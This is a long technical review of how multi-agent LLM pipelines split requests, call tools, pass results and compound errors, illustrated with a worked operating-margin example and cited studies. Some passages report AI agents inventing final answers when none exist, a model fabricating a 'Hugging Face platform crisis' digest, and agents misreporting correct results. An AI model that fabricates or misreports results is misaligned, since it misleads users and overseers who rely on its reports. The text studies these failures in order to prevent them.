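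Splitting at sentence boundaries causes similar losses. *AgentWeave* (2026) gives a two-sentence example. The first sentence states that the film *We're No Angels* centred on three escaped convicts, and the second names two of the actors and asks who played the third. A simple split leaves the first sentence with no question and the second without the film's title or the context needed to understand "the third". AgentWeave keeps a request whole when it can't establish that a split is safe, and in this case it correctly answered Humphrey Bogart.

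Planners also add details the user never gave. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on requests for several facts at once, such as the publication years of five books. When one planner had to find the publication year of *The Calamity Club*, a book newer than its training data, it sent the worker a clear, specific question about the release year of a film with that title.

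This problem mattered most for recent facts. For facts older than the models' training cutoffs, a single agent with a search tool and a planner that had to delegate every item both averaged 77%. For newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the planner with workers 66%. The largest drop was on GDP growth in 2025, where GPT-5 scored 89% alone and 35% with workers. Wrongly added details don't explain the whole difference, since workers also failed to report when they couldn't open a page, and planners sometimes rejected correct answers.

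A simple safeguard is to give every worker the original request as well as its own part, as the prompt in *Select-Then-Decompose* does. The worker can then see "2025" even if the planner dropped it. HybridFlow keeps the original request out of the cloud, which exposes less of the user's text. Its plans begin with a step that restates the essential facts for later steps. If that step drops "2025", a worker in the cloud can't recover it.

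### Checking and repairing a plan

Code can check the form of a plan before any worker starts. HybridFlow requires:

- a single starting step, from which every other step can be reached;
- no cycles;
- exactly one final step, with nothing after it;
- at most seven steps;
- dependencies that match the content, so that each step uses only results that the steps it depends on produce.

If a plan breaks one of these rules, the code tries to repair it. It removes dependencies that don't match the content, breaks any remaining cycles at the link the planner reported the least confidence in, and attaches stray steps to the starting step. After two failed rounds, it runs the steps one after another.

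Suppose the margin plan has four steps: restate the request, find A's change, find B's change and compare. The planner mistakenly makes B's step depend on the comparison, which needs B's result. The code finds that B's step doesn't use the comparison and removes the link. B's step now has no dependencies, so the code attaches it to the first step, and A's and B's steps can run at the same time.

Dong and colleagues measured how often this was necessary with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, as the planner. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveBench-Reasoning contains reasoning problems.

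| | Valid at once | Repaired | Run as a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plans, GPQA | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of plans, LiveBench-Reasoning | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Correct answers, GPQA | 53.5% | 52.4% | 52.8% |
| Seconds per question, GPQA | 15.3 | 15.3 | 16.7 |

The fallback added about a second and a half and had no visible effect on accuracy. However, only 44 questions needed it, too few to reveal even a ten-point difference. A stronger planner would probably make fewer formal mistakes, but almost half the questions with valid plans still got wrong answers, and a margin plan that left out company B would still pass these rules.

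Code can catch some of these omissions, for example by checking that every year and company name in the request appears in at least one sub-question. For a broader check, Li and colleagues use a model to extract the key requirements from the request, match them against the sub-questions and look for duplicates. They added this check because more than 15% of requests still had missing or redundant parts after they had told the planner to avoid both.

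They also trained a small model to predict, from a sub-question and a worker's description, how well that worker would answer. If no worker is likely to answer well, the planner replans the sub-question. In doubtful cases, the system compares the sub-question with ones that workers have already solved. If it finds a similar one, the wording is probably the problem, and the planner rewrites the sub-question. Otherwise, the sub-question is probably too complex, and the planner splits it further.

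On 292 questions that combined searching and calculation, GPT-4o scored 33.3% without splitting, 30.0% with an unchecked split and 43.7% with the full system. Removing the check for missing and redundant parts from the full system lowered the score to 36.6%. The gap between no split and an unchecked split is about ten questions and could be chance. The gain from the checks is more convincing, but the checks more than doubled the running time.

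If most requests follow a pattern, the developer can also write the outline of the split and leave only the details to the planner. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes this approach. For margin comparisons, the outline could be one fixed sub-question per company, with slots for the company's name and the two years.

### How much a bad first stage matters

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied a pipeline made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. Despite its name, the planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question instead of writing sub-questions. The executor then answered the same question after seeing the planner's answer, and the critic reviewed the result and gave the final answer.

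The study tested eight ways of assigning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper names both versions 3.5 and 4) to the three roles. The table shows how often each model was wrong as the planner.

| Planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

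Barrak concludes that the vast majority of failures that later stages couldn't correct began with the planner, but gives no exact share. The paper's rule for assigning blame favors this conclusion, because a failure counts as the planner's whenever the planner and the executor are both wrong, even if the question was too hard for every model.

The paper's other figures suggest that a weak planner did limited damage. With GPT-4o as the planner, the first answer was wrong in 213 of 526 AGIEval runs, but the reported accuracies imply only 84 wrong final answers. Reversing the order of the models also made little difference. Gemini, then Claude, then GPT-4o scored 92.4% on AGIEval, 99.2% on PythonIO and 83.8% on LogiQA, while the reverse order scored 90.9%, 99.2% and 80.6%.

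These later stages could correct earlier errors because they received the original question and could answer it from scratch. A worker that receives only "How did A's operating margin change?" can't answer the original question, so errors in a real plan are probably harder to correct than they were in this experiment.

Barrak also compared two ways of passing work between stages. In the simple version, each stage passed on the question and a one-letter answer. In the structured version, the system validated each output, passed it on in a consistent format and kept a record. The structured version did better in 17 of 24 comparisons and worse in five. Its average gain was 4.4 points on AGIEval, 17.3 on PythonIO and about two on LogiQA. The largest gain, from 61.4% to 97.6%, came on PythonIO with Claude in all three roles.

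The handoff can't explain most of that gain. Claude answered 53.5% of the PythonIO questions correctly on its own but 96.1% as the planner in the structured version. The planner works before any handoff, so something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the way the code read the answers.

The paper also reports how often each model repaired earlier mistakes. As executor, Claude had a repair rate of 10.0% and Gemini had 1.3%, but Claude sometimes carried out plans from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and Gemini never did. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. On two benchmarks that combination matched Gemini alone, and on LogiQA it scored slightly lower (83.8% against 84.5%).

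### Too few parts and too many

OrchestraBench includes a small experiment on splitting a task into the right number of steps. Chen and colleagues gave 20 arithmetic tasks structured like (3 + 5) × (10 − 4) to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correct split for this example has three steps, with results 8, 6 and 48. The model solved each task once in a single step and once with a plan. The planned runs produced all the expected results in the right number of steps. The single-step runs produced 37% of the expected results and had two steps too few.

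All 40 final answers were correct. A single-step run that gives only the final answer has one of the three results, so the way the experiment measures a split almost guarantees a score near 33%. The experiment shows that a plan makes intermediate results available for inspection, but not that a plan improves the answer.

Splitting a request into too few sub-questions can make each one harder to answer. Stojanovska and colleagues found that planners sometimes packed several items into one query, which made the worker's task harder. They saw this more often in systems with workers than in single agents.

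The evidence on splitting a request into too many parts comes from grading generated output rather than from tool use. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes a model that grades output by breaking the prompt into sub-questions. On 200 test samples, its average error was 0.083 with up to 10 sub-questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20 and 0.072 with 21 to 30. The longest lists repeated some requirements, included others that were not in the prompt, and led to more replies in the wrong format. The best number of sub-questions for grading has little bearing on a tool pipeline, but duplicate and irrelevant sub-questions would cause trouble there too.

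Splitting a task into very small parts can still work well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, which gives every step of its puzzle to a separate model call. Any of the million calls could fail, but the system corrects errors at each step and discards replies whose structure suggests a mistake. This approach needs steps that are easy to define and correct separately.

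The operating-margin request could be split into two parts, one per company, or eight, one per figure. If two workers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right 90% of the time. Eight workers would each need to be right 98.7% of the time to match that. They might reach that accuracy, since looking up one figure is easier than calculating a whole margin. But four workers would have to open each company's report, and they could return figures in different units, as LlamaIndex's workers did for Uber and Lyft. With two parts, one worker takes all four of a company's figures from the same report and can check that the units match before calculating the margin.

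## Running the tool sequences and writing the final answer

In the two-part plan, A's worker receives the question "By how many percentage points did A's operating margin change from 2024 to 2025?" and runs its three steps in order. Each step has a contract that specifies what the step receives, which arguments it needs, what it must return and when it stops.

| Step | Input | Arguments | Expected output | Stops when |
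|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The sub-question | Company "A", year 2025, type "annual report" | One document, with its company and the year it covers | A document matches, or the attempts run out |
| Extract | That document | The four figures wanted | Revenue and operating income for 2024 and 2025, each with its unit and page | All four figures are present, or one is marked missing |
| Compute | The four figures | None from the model | +2.0, in percentage points | The program returns a number, or reports that an input is missing |

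The last column has to cover failure as well as success. If the extraction step is allowed to return only numbers, a model that can't find A's operating income has to make up a number to produce valid output.

*HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts of this kind for tools that run physics simulations. The model supplies the scientific arguments, such as the number of particle collisions to simulate, and code fills in the rest, such as where to store files. Before a tool runs, code compares the arguments with their declared types and rejects any that don't match. If the tool fails, code returns a short error message in a standard format, so the model doesn't have to search a long log for the cause.

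Some code also repairs arguments. The system built by Strehlow and colleagues tries a simple conversion when an argument has the wrong type, for example from the text "2025" to the number 2025. That conversion is harmless, but converting dates is riskier. Midnight on January 1, 2026 in London is still December 31, 2025 in New York, so converting a timestamp between time zones can change the year. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) found that unsuitable date conversions were the typical cause of wrong time values in agent software.

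### Loud and quiet failures

A failure can be loud, producing an error, or quiet, producing output that looks normal. The table shows how a fixed sequence handles each kind if the developer has added no further checks.

| Failure | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud:** timeout | The search for A's report doesn't respond | The worker stops at the time limit, or follows a branch written for this case |
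| **Loud:** malformed call | The model leaves out a closing bracket | The code can't read the call, so no tool runs |
| **Loud:** rejected argument | The year is "latest" where the tool needs a number | The tool returns an error, and the model can correct the call if the code allows another attempt |
| **Quiet:** empty result read as "none" | A search for corrections to B's accounts can't reach the database and returns an empty list | The worker reports that B made no corrections |
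| **Quiet:** wrong year | A search for the "2025 report" finds one published in 2025 that covers 2024 | The worker computes the change from 2023 to 2024 |
| **Quiet:** stale data | The search returns a stored copy of B's report from before the restatement | The worker reports a gain of 0.5 points instead of 2.5 |
| **Quiet:** wrong unit | B's worker reports the change as a percentage of the old margin | The final-answer stage compares figures in different units |

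A fixed order helps when a step raises an error, because the developer can see which step failed and what it needed. It doesn't help when a step returns a wrong result without raising an error, since every later step runs correctly on the wrong input.

The wrong unit can reverse the answer. B's margin rose from 12% to 12.5%, an increase of 0.5 percentage points, or 4.2% in relative terms. If A's worker returns "2.0" in percentage points and B's returns "4.2" as a relative increase, B's margin appears to have risen more. Mixing up thousands and millions is less dangerous here. If both of a company's figures for a year are in thousands, the units cancel out. If only operating income is in thousands, A's 2025 margin comes out at 17,000%, which a simple limit would catch.

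A good contract lets the code catch some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the extraction step must copy the year from the heading above each figure, the code can compare it with the year in the request and stop when they differ. If the output has a field for the unit, the code can reject "percent" when the plan specifies "percentage points".

Careless code can send a broken tool call to the user. In the plain-text method that Strehlow and colleagues tested, a formatting mistake can cause this because the code treats any reply without a valid call as the final answer.

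The best count of what causes such faults comes from Shah and colleagues, who studied 385 faults sampled from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch between the form of the data one component produced and the form another expected. The second most common, at 21.9%, was changes in outside software that the project relied on. The sample came from problems that developers had reported and resolved, so it must underrepresent failures that nobody noticed.

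### Ten runs with purpose-built tools and ten without

Menzo and colleagues also tested how much purpose-built tools helped. They asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to simulate collisions that produce leptoquarks, a hypothetical type of particle, at three masses. The agent then had to recover those masses from the simulated debris. A run succeeded if the results peaked within 10% of each mass.

The agent succeeded in seven of ten runs when it had tools made for each stage of the simulation. It succeeded in none of the ten runs where it had only general tools for running commands, editing files and executing Python, plus tested instructions for starting the physics programs.

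Malformed calls explain part of the gap. A purpose-built tool takes a few short arguments, such as a file name and a number of events. A general tool may take an entire script as one argument, and the model has to encode every quotation mark and line break correctly. The model made at least one malformed call in nine of the ten runs with general tools. The code returned the error to the model and allowed two retries, but about half of these failures still ended the run. With purpose-built tools, the model made malformed calls in two runs and recovered both times.

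The other cause was less obvious. Four of the runs with general tools reached the stage of producing mass values, but the values were missing or collapsed to zero. One of the four had no malformed calls, so correct formatting alone would not have been enough. Purpose-built tools didn't eliminate this kind of failure either. All ten runs with those tools completed every stage of the simulation, but three still got the masses wrong.

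With ten runs per set of tools, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 35% to 93% with purpose-built tools and from 0% to 31% with general ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The purpose-built set also included a program for reconstructing particle masses, so some of the gain came from physics the developers had already worked out. The agent chose the order of its calls in both versions, so the experiment is evidence for narrow tools, not for a fixed sequence. Menzo and colleagues expect stronger models to gain less from purpose-built tools.

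### Silent failures in one production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of quiet failures. It studies a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and uses models from eight providers. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

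In one incident, the evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a general error for a server that got a bad response from another server. The main model provider had become unavailable, so the assistant had switched to a backup, but the daytime jobs had already used up the backup's free quota. The backup's reply gave this reason. It then disappeared over three handoffs:

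1. The program that communicates with the providers wrapped the reply in a general 502 error.
2. The next program passed on the error without reading the text inside it.
3. The last program kept only the code and its standard description.

Each program handled the error reasonably, but the alert that reached Wu contained nothing about the quota. A margin pipeline could lose information in the same way if "search quota used up" became "search failed" and then "no report found", which is a false statement about the company.

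Another incident shows how an empty result can mislead. Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because the operating system denied the scheduled job access to the disk. Wu ran diagnostic programs, but the system silently denied them access too, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded the empty results as normal. Wu has since made these programs save their error messages separately and label denied requests as denied.

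In four incidents, the output contained invented content, which was worse than no output. In one, a faulty character in a web page caused a model request to fail with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A job that collected notes saved this message as if it were a note. A later model call, instructed to look for themes across the notes, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it as a routine digest. There was no crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most important repair changed one line of code so that log messages go to a separate channel from the data.

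Ordinary code can also fabricate output. When the model call in a weekly review failed, code assembled leftover headings into what looked like a review and recorded that the model had succeeded. In another incident, code read a model's output by line position. When the model omitted one line, every later field moved up by one, and users received a separator in place of a title. Labelled fields would have prevented this error.

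A study of one system can show that such failures happen and how, but not how common they are. Wu included only failures that had been silent, so the study can't estimate what share of all failures are. A person reading the output found about 70% of the incidents, and the system's 4,286 automatic tests found almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test would never have entered the study. Wu also classified the incidents without independent reviewers, with help from Claude, which had helped build the system and drafted the paper. Still, Shah and colleagues found across many projects that weak error handling and sparse logs hide the causes of faults, so the lost quota message is probably not peculiar to Wu's code.

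### Faults in the final answer

When both workers succeed, the final-answer stage can easily compare their results. Its typical errors occur when a result is missing, wrong, hard to find in a long text, or in conflict with another.

If B's worker fails, the model may **fill the gap** by estimating B's margin from memory or treating a missing change as zero. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency in six deep-research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report. They altered a detail in answerable questions so that no answer fitted, and the correct response was to report that there was none. The table covers 25 altered and 25 ordinary questions. A question counts as correct if the agent got it right in either of two runs.

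| Agent | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Altered questions correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% |

Salesforce's agent declined 80% of the questions that had no answer, but it also declined 80% of questions overall, so it evidently couldn't distinguish a question without an answer from one it had failed to answer. Because the questions were unusually hard, the scores are a poor guide to everyday use. The commercial agents often made up a final answer even when the earlier steps contained no invented claims, whereas Salesforce's agent declined.

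The final call can also **rely on a wrong result**. It normally receives a worker's number without the report behind it, so nothing in its input shows that "0.5 points" came from accounts that B later corrected. Even an agent with all the evidence in its context can accept a bad intermediate conclusion. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a snooker match from a list of clues. One clue gave a range of years in which the loser had turned professional. The agent settled on a match early, checked that clue against the winner's career instead of the loser's, and kept the match to the end. In the operating-margin example, the equivalent would be attaching A's figure to B.

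A model can omit an important figure when it summarises. In the mathematics debate that Gao and colleagues describe, the correct answer of 55 disappeared from a summary that mentioned only disagreement. The same could happen in a margin pipeline that condenses long drafts before the final call. "A's profitability improved strongly, while B's improved slightly" is true and identifies the right winner, but it doesn't give the size of the gap to a user who asks for it.

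Finally, the stage can **fail to reconcile a conflict**. Suppose B's worker finds a 2025 margin of 12.5% in the original report and 14.5% in the corrected one. The model might use the first figure it reads, average the two or report both without choosing. It should use the figure from the newer document, even if the older figure appears more often. Zhan and colleagues found that agents tended to favour repeated information. The agents ignored 84% of small groups of similar, highly relevant passages and 74% of large ones. News stories may repeat the original figure many times while the correction appears once, so this tendency would favour the wrong figure.

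### A right answer that loses the vote

The final-answer stage can also **fail to use a right result**. The best-documented example is in *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases but the combined system was right in only 87.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond set. They could read one another's answers, propose new ones and vote. The agent whose answer won then wrote the final reply, with access to all the answers and the reasons for the votes.

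The percentages are based on 198 questions, of which the combined system got 173 right and 25 wrong. At least one agent had the correct answer on 16 of the 25 it got wrong. Two or more agents were correct on five of those 16, and only one of the four was correct on the other 11.

In one case, agents were asked how many of six stars a telescope instrument could detect. Tian and colleagues report that only Claude's answer identified one of the stars as bright enough to overload the detector. The vote went to Gemini's answer, which was wrong, and a justification for choosing it praised it for identifying the overload. The voters seem to have attributed Claude's point to Gemini's detailed explanation.

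The 95.5% figure overstates the score a better final stage could reach, because the questions are multiple choice with four options. Four agents guessing independently would include the right answer 68% of the time, but the final stage couldn't tell which guess was right. Some of the 16 lost answers may have been lucky guesses. The combined system answered only three more questions correctly than Gemini alone, which scored 85.9%, and that difference could easily be chance.

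*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports a larger gap. Several systems of communicating agents scored 13 to 14 percentage points below the share of questions on which at least one agent's first answer was right. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, an open committee of agents chose that wrong answer in 73% of cases, and a version called the evidence board did so in 60%. Longer discussion did not help. In a separate test of five-agent groups, at least 90% of runs ended after one round.

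Adding agents does not reliably solve the problem either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that larger groups did better in some settings and no better or worse in others, including several tests on FinQA, the set of financial calculations. Extra agents can contribute evidence, but they also make it easier for a majority to override the agent that is right.

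These systems differ from the operating-margin pipeline, where the two workers answer different questions and there is nothing to vote on. The results apply when a pipeline sends the same sub-question to several workers, or when one worker returns two values for the same figure. The final-answer stage then needs a better rule than counting answers, such as preferring a corrected report to the one it replaces.

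### Error rates by stage

Two studies from 2026 measured where deep-research agents go wrong. Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into segments that each had a single purpose, such as searching or comparing candidates. They used models to flag segments that might contain harmful errors, and experts reviewed the flags.

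Errors appeared in 2.9% of the search segments, 60.5% of those in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer. Because of the labelling rules, these rates are not enough to conclude that search is almost solved and that the last steps are the weak point.

A failed search didn't count as an error by itself, which keeps the error rate for search low. A segment did count if it relied on an earlier mistake or repeated it in the answer, which raises the rate for the last steps. Errors occurred in 97.3% of failed runs, 36.9% of successful runs and 67.7% of all runs, which implies that about 51% of runs failed. The error rate for final answers was almost the same, at 51.8%, so many of those final segments may have counted as errors mainly because they stated a wrong answer from an earlier step.

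Harmful errors occurred in 36.9% of successful runs, so a correct final answer doesn't prove that the steps behind it were sound.

Zhan and colleagues checked agents' individual claims and whether the agents followed each instruction. In the six agents they tested, between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% cited a document that didn't support them, although a different retrieved document did. The five agents whose plans were visible ignored between 4% and 28% of the conditions in the user's request. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model could have learned it in training. The rates are also higher than a typical user would see. The researchers chose 75 of the 100 test questions because they had produced many such errors in two other agents, and designed the other 25 to have no answer.

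Neither study tested a fixed pipeline. A margin worker doesn't choose among dozens of candidates, and code does its arithmetic, so it should avoid many of the errors that Wang and colleagues found in the decision segments. A model that writes the final answer can still make claims that don't match their sources.

### Passing references instead of copies

Each time a model rewrites a result for the next stage, it can change or drop something. A pipeline can avoid this by storing the result and giving the model a short reference to it.

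Shu and colleagues described a version of this for AWS in December 2024 and called it payload referencing. When a specialist agent returns a block of code, the system gives the block an identifier and marks it with tags before the supervisor reads it. The supervisor can still read the code, but to send it to a testing agent, it writes only the identifier, which the system replaces with the original block.

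The researchers tested this on 30 software tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role.

| | Supervisor rewrites the code | Supervisor sends a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 73% | 90% |
| Tokens written per message | 539 | 374 |
| Supervisor's communication time per turn | 48.8 seconds | 35.4 seconds |
| User's waiting time per turn | 159.8 seconds | 168.7 seconds |

The supervisor wrote less and finished its messages sooner, but users waited slightly longer. Shu and colleagues suggest that the specialists worked for more turns, which may also have helped them complete more tasks. The rise from 73% to 90% is five tasks out of 30, so it could be partly chance. Current models probably copy code more accurately than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, which would reduce the gain in accuracy. The token savings don't depend on copying mistakes, so they should last longer.

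The simulation tools in HEPTAPOD follow the same principle with files. A tool that generates 10,000 collisions saves them to a file and returns the file's location. The next tool opens the file, so the model never has to read or copy the collisions.

In the operating-margin pipeline, the model could write "A's margin rose by [A_change] percentage points" in the final call, and code could replace the reference with 2.0. This guarantees that the number in the answer is the one the worker computed, but the worker could have been wrong, and the model could still put B's reference where A's belongs.

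### Passing status and sources with each result

A bare value doesn't tell the final-answer stage whether a worker finished, what it measured or where it looked. A fuller record does. If B's worker can't open the report, it could return:

```
{"company": "B",
 "measure": "change in operating margin",
 "from": 2024, "to": 2025,
 "value": null, "unit": "percentage points",
 "status": "access denied",
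 "source": "B annual report 2025"}
```

The status should at least distinguish a completed search that found nothing from a search that couldn't run. A completed search might justify the statement "B has not published this figure", but a search that couldn't run justifies only "the system could not open B's report". Treating the two as the same helped hide the cause of Wu's backup failure for weeks. An error message also belongs in the status field, never the value field, where a later model call might interpret it as information about the company.

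Source labels help even when the information is true. In another of Wu's incidents, a model received a list of new research papers relevant to Wu's project, with no explanation of why they were included. It then wrote, falsely, that the project had publicly released a new version. Wu later labelled each source by its credibility and required models to mark how strong the evidence was for each connection they drew. Together with other instructions against invention, this reduced certain kinds of unsupported wording by 53% to 92% in one job. Because Wu made these changes together, the effect of the labels alone is unknown. The measurement also counted phrases, not false claims.

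Code should attach the source wherever possible. The agents studied by Zhan and colleagues often cited the wrong document, so a citation that a model writes from memory is weak evidence. In a fixed sequence, the code has just opened the report, so it can copy the title, date and page into the record. If two reports contain different values for the same figure, the dates then show which report is newer.

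The system also has to act on the status. In the most elaborate method from Strehlow and colleagues, one model call compares the combined results with the request and may return only "finished" or "reiterate", and a different call writes the reply. For the margin request, code can make this decision by checking that both records are complete and that their years and units match. It can also compare 2.0 with 0.5. If B's record is incomplete, code can withhold the comparison and have the final call report A's gain and explain what is missing for B.

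## How errors pass from one stage to the next

A worker's record can be complete, with the right years and units, and still contain a wrong figure that every later step relies on. People usually estimate the chance that the whole run succeeds by multiplying the steps' success rates. If each of the eight steps in the operating-margin pipeline is right 95% of the time, that chance is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. If code does the two calculations without error, six uncertain steps remain and the chance rises to about 74%.

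The product of the steps' success rates falls quickly as a chain gets longer. When each step is right 99% of the time, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts the product at 90.4% for ten steps and 36.6% for a hundred.

### What the simple product assumes

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that this formula assumes the steps fail independently and the answer is right only if every step is right. The second assumption rules out repair, where a later step corrects an earlier mistake and the answer is still right.

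If the steps are not independent, the same 95% per step can give very different success rates for whole runs. Suppose no step ever fails on nine requests out of ten, and every step fails half the time on the tenth. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but just over 90% of runs succeed, because the failures fall on the same few requests. If instead no two steps ever failed on the same request, 8 × 5% = 40% of runs would fail and 60% would succeed. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring each step's success rate only on runs in which all the earlier steps were right. The product of those rates is the exact success rate for whole runs, whether or not the steps are independent.

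In *Planner-as-Router*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) took each step's accuracy from separate single-step tasks, multiplied these accuracies, and compared the product with the pipeline's actual success rate on multi-step business tasks. With Claude Opus 4.7 on every step, the product was 43.1% and the actual success rate was 27.8%. In a pilot with a mixture of cheap and expensive models, the figures were 77.5% and 25.0%. More likely than not, the steps were harder inside the workflow than as separate tasks, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. They also suggest that errors may amplify along the chain, but multiplying the accuracies already assumes that a single error makes the run fail, so any further errors it causes can't lower the success rate. They call the result preliminary.

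A poor result from a long run may have causes other than compounding errors. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that a tool-using agent with the model Qwen 72B answered 25.0% of questions about program code correctly, compared with 58.3% for another design. The agent took 4.8 steps on average. By the paper's estimate, steps with 90% accuracy would give about 59% overall. For compounding alone to lower the result to 25%, each step would have to be right only about 75% of the time. The agent also got stuck in loops of aimless exploration and misreported correct results, so compounding is at most part of the explanation.

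The assumption that every step matters also fails in the margin example, at least if the user only wants to know which company had the larger margin gain. B's 2025 operating income is $68.75 million, and its margin gain stays below A's as long as the worker extracts a figure under $77 million. If the worker misread the income as $68.57 million, it would report a gain of 0.47 points instead of 0.5, and the pipeline would still name A.

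### Adding repair

To allow for repair, let q<sub>n</sub> be the probability that the result is right after stage n. Let e be the chance that a stage spoils a right result, and r the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Then

q<sub>n+1</sub> = q<sub>n</sub>(1 − e) + (1 − q<sub>n</sub>)r.

The first term covers results that were right and stayed right, and the second covers wrong results that the stage corrected. With e = 0.05 and r = 0.2, a result that starts out right has a 95% chance of being right after one stage. After two stages the chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 91.25%, and after four it is 86.3%, compared with 81.5% without repair.

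A long chain doesn't fall to zero. It settles where each stage repairs as many results as it spoils, so qe = (1 − q)r, which gives

q = r/(e + r).

Here that is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. The table shows how much depends on r when e is 5%.

| Chance of repair per stage | After 4 stages | After 8 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 35.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 81.7% | 67.5% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
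| 8% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 63.9% | 61.5% |
| 20% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 80.1% | 80.0% |

In a short pipeline, modest repair makes little difference, so preventing errors matters more. The formula also shows that an extra reviewing stage can do harm. A reviewer with e = 0.05 and r = 0.2 raises a success rate that is below 80%, but lowers a 95% success rate to 91.25%.

The formula assumes a single chain of stages with the same e and r throughout, but the margin pipeline has two branches, and nothing in A's branch can repair an error in B's. A developer has to measure e and r on the pipeline itself. The 17.2-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues reported for independent agents is an estimate of extra work from execution logs, so it can't replace those measurements.

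### Why later stages repair so little

To repair an error, a later stage has to notice that something is wrong and then find the right value. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured these two steps separately on mathematics and science questions. In one set of tests, three copies of a model read one another's answers and could revise their own over five rounds. In another, a single model reviewed its own answer once.

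In the group tests, models changed between 1% and 21% of their answers from one round to the next, depending on the model and the questions. Across both kinds of test, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. Combined with the share of answers that were initially wrong, these rates imply that the models in the group tests repaired very roughly 1% to 8% of wrong answers per round. In five of the eight groups, accuracy changed by at most two points between the first round and the last.

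GPT-4.1 corrected more of its wrong answers when it reviewed its own work on graduate-level science questions, about 22% by the same calculation. But its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so it must have changed around 14% of its right answers to wrong ones. That is hard to reconcile with the report by Nilayam and colleagues that models hardly ever changed a right answer. They also counted any change in the answer as a detection, even if the model had simply recalculated and got a different result.

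All of these models could see the original question and work out the answer again. The later stages of a tool pipeline often can't redo the work, because they receive figures without the report they came from. The step that calculates B's margin gets four numbers, and the final-answer stage gets only the changes in A's and B's margins. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a case in which a wrong cost figure, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, is used to calculate a growth rate, which then leads to a sentence about rising costs. A reviewer without the company's accounts approves that sentence.

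### One misread figure, step by step

Suppose B's worker opens the right report but swaps two digits, and reads 2025 operating income as $86.75 million instead of $68.75 million.

| Step | Correct run | Run with the misread figure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | B's 2025 annual report | The same report |
| Extract 2025 operating income | $68.75 million | $86.75 million |
| Calculate B's 2025 margin | 12.5% | 15.8% |
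| Calculate B's change from 2024 | +0.5 points | +3.8 points |
| Compare with A's +2.0 points | A | B |

No step raises an error. The extracted value is a number in the right unit, from the right page of the right document. All four figures are present, and the years match the request. The calculation program computes 86.75/550 − 60/500 exactly. B's record reaches the final stage with a status of "complete" and a correct citation. Since 3.8 is larger than 2.0, the pipeline names B. A better model in the last stage would give the same answer, since it would compare the same two numbers.

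The wrong figure is also plausible. It implies that B's operating income grew by 45%, and companies do sometimes report growth that high, but the actual growth was 15%. The report still contains the correct figure, but no step after extraction opens the report.

The earlier an error occurs in the pipeline, the more steps it can affect. A mistake in B's extraction affects the calculation and the final answer, and a mistake in B's search also affects the extraction. A mistake in the first split, such as putting the wrong year in both sub-questions, affects all seven steps that follow. Comparing A's and B's results would not reveal this mistake, because both would be for the same wrong year.

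### Injected faults in OrchestraBench

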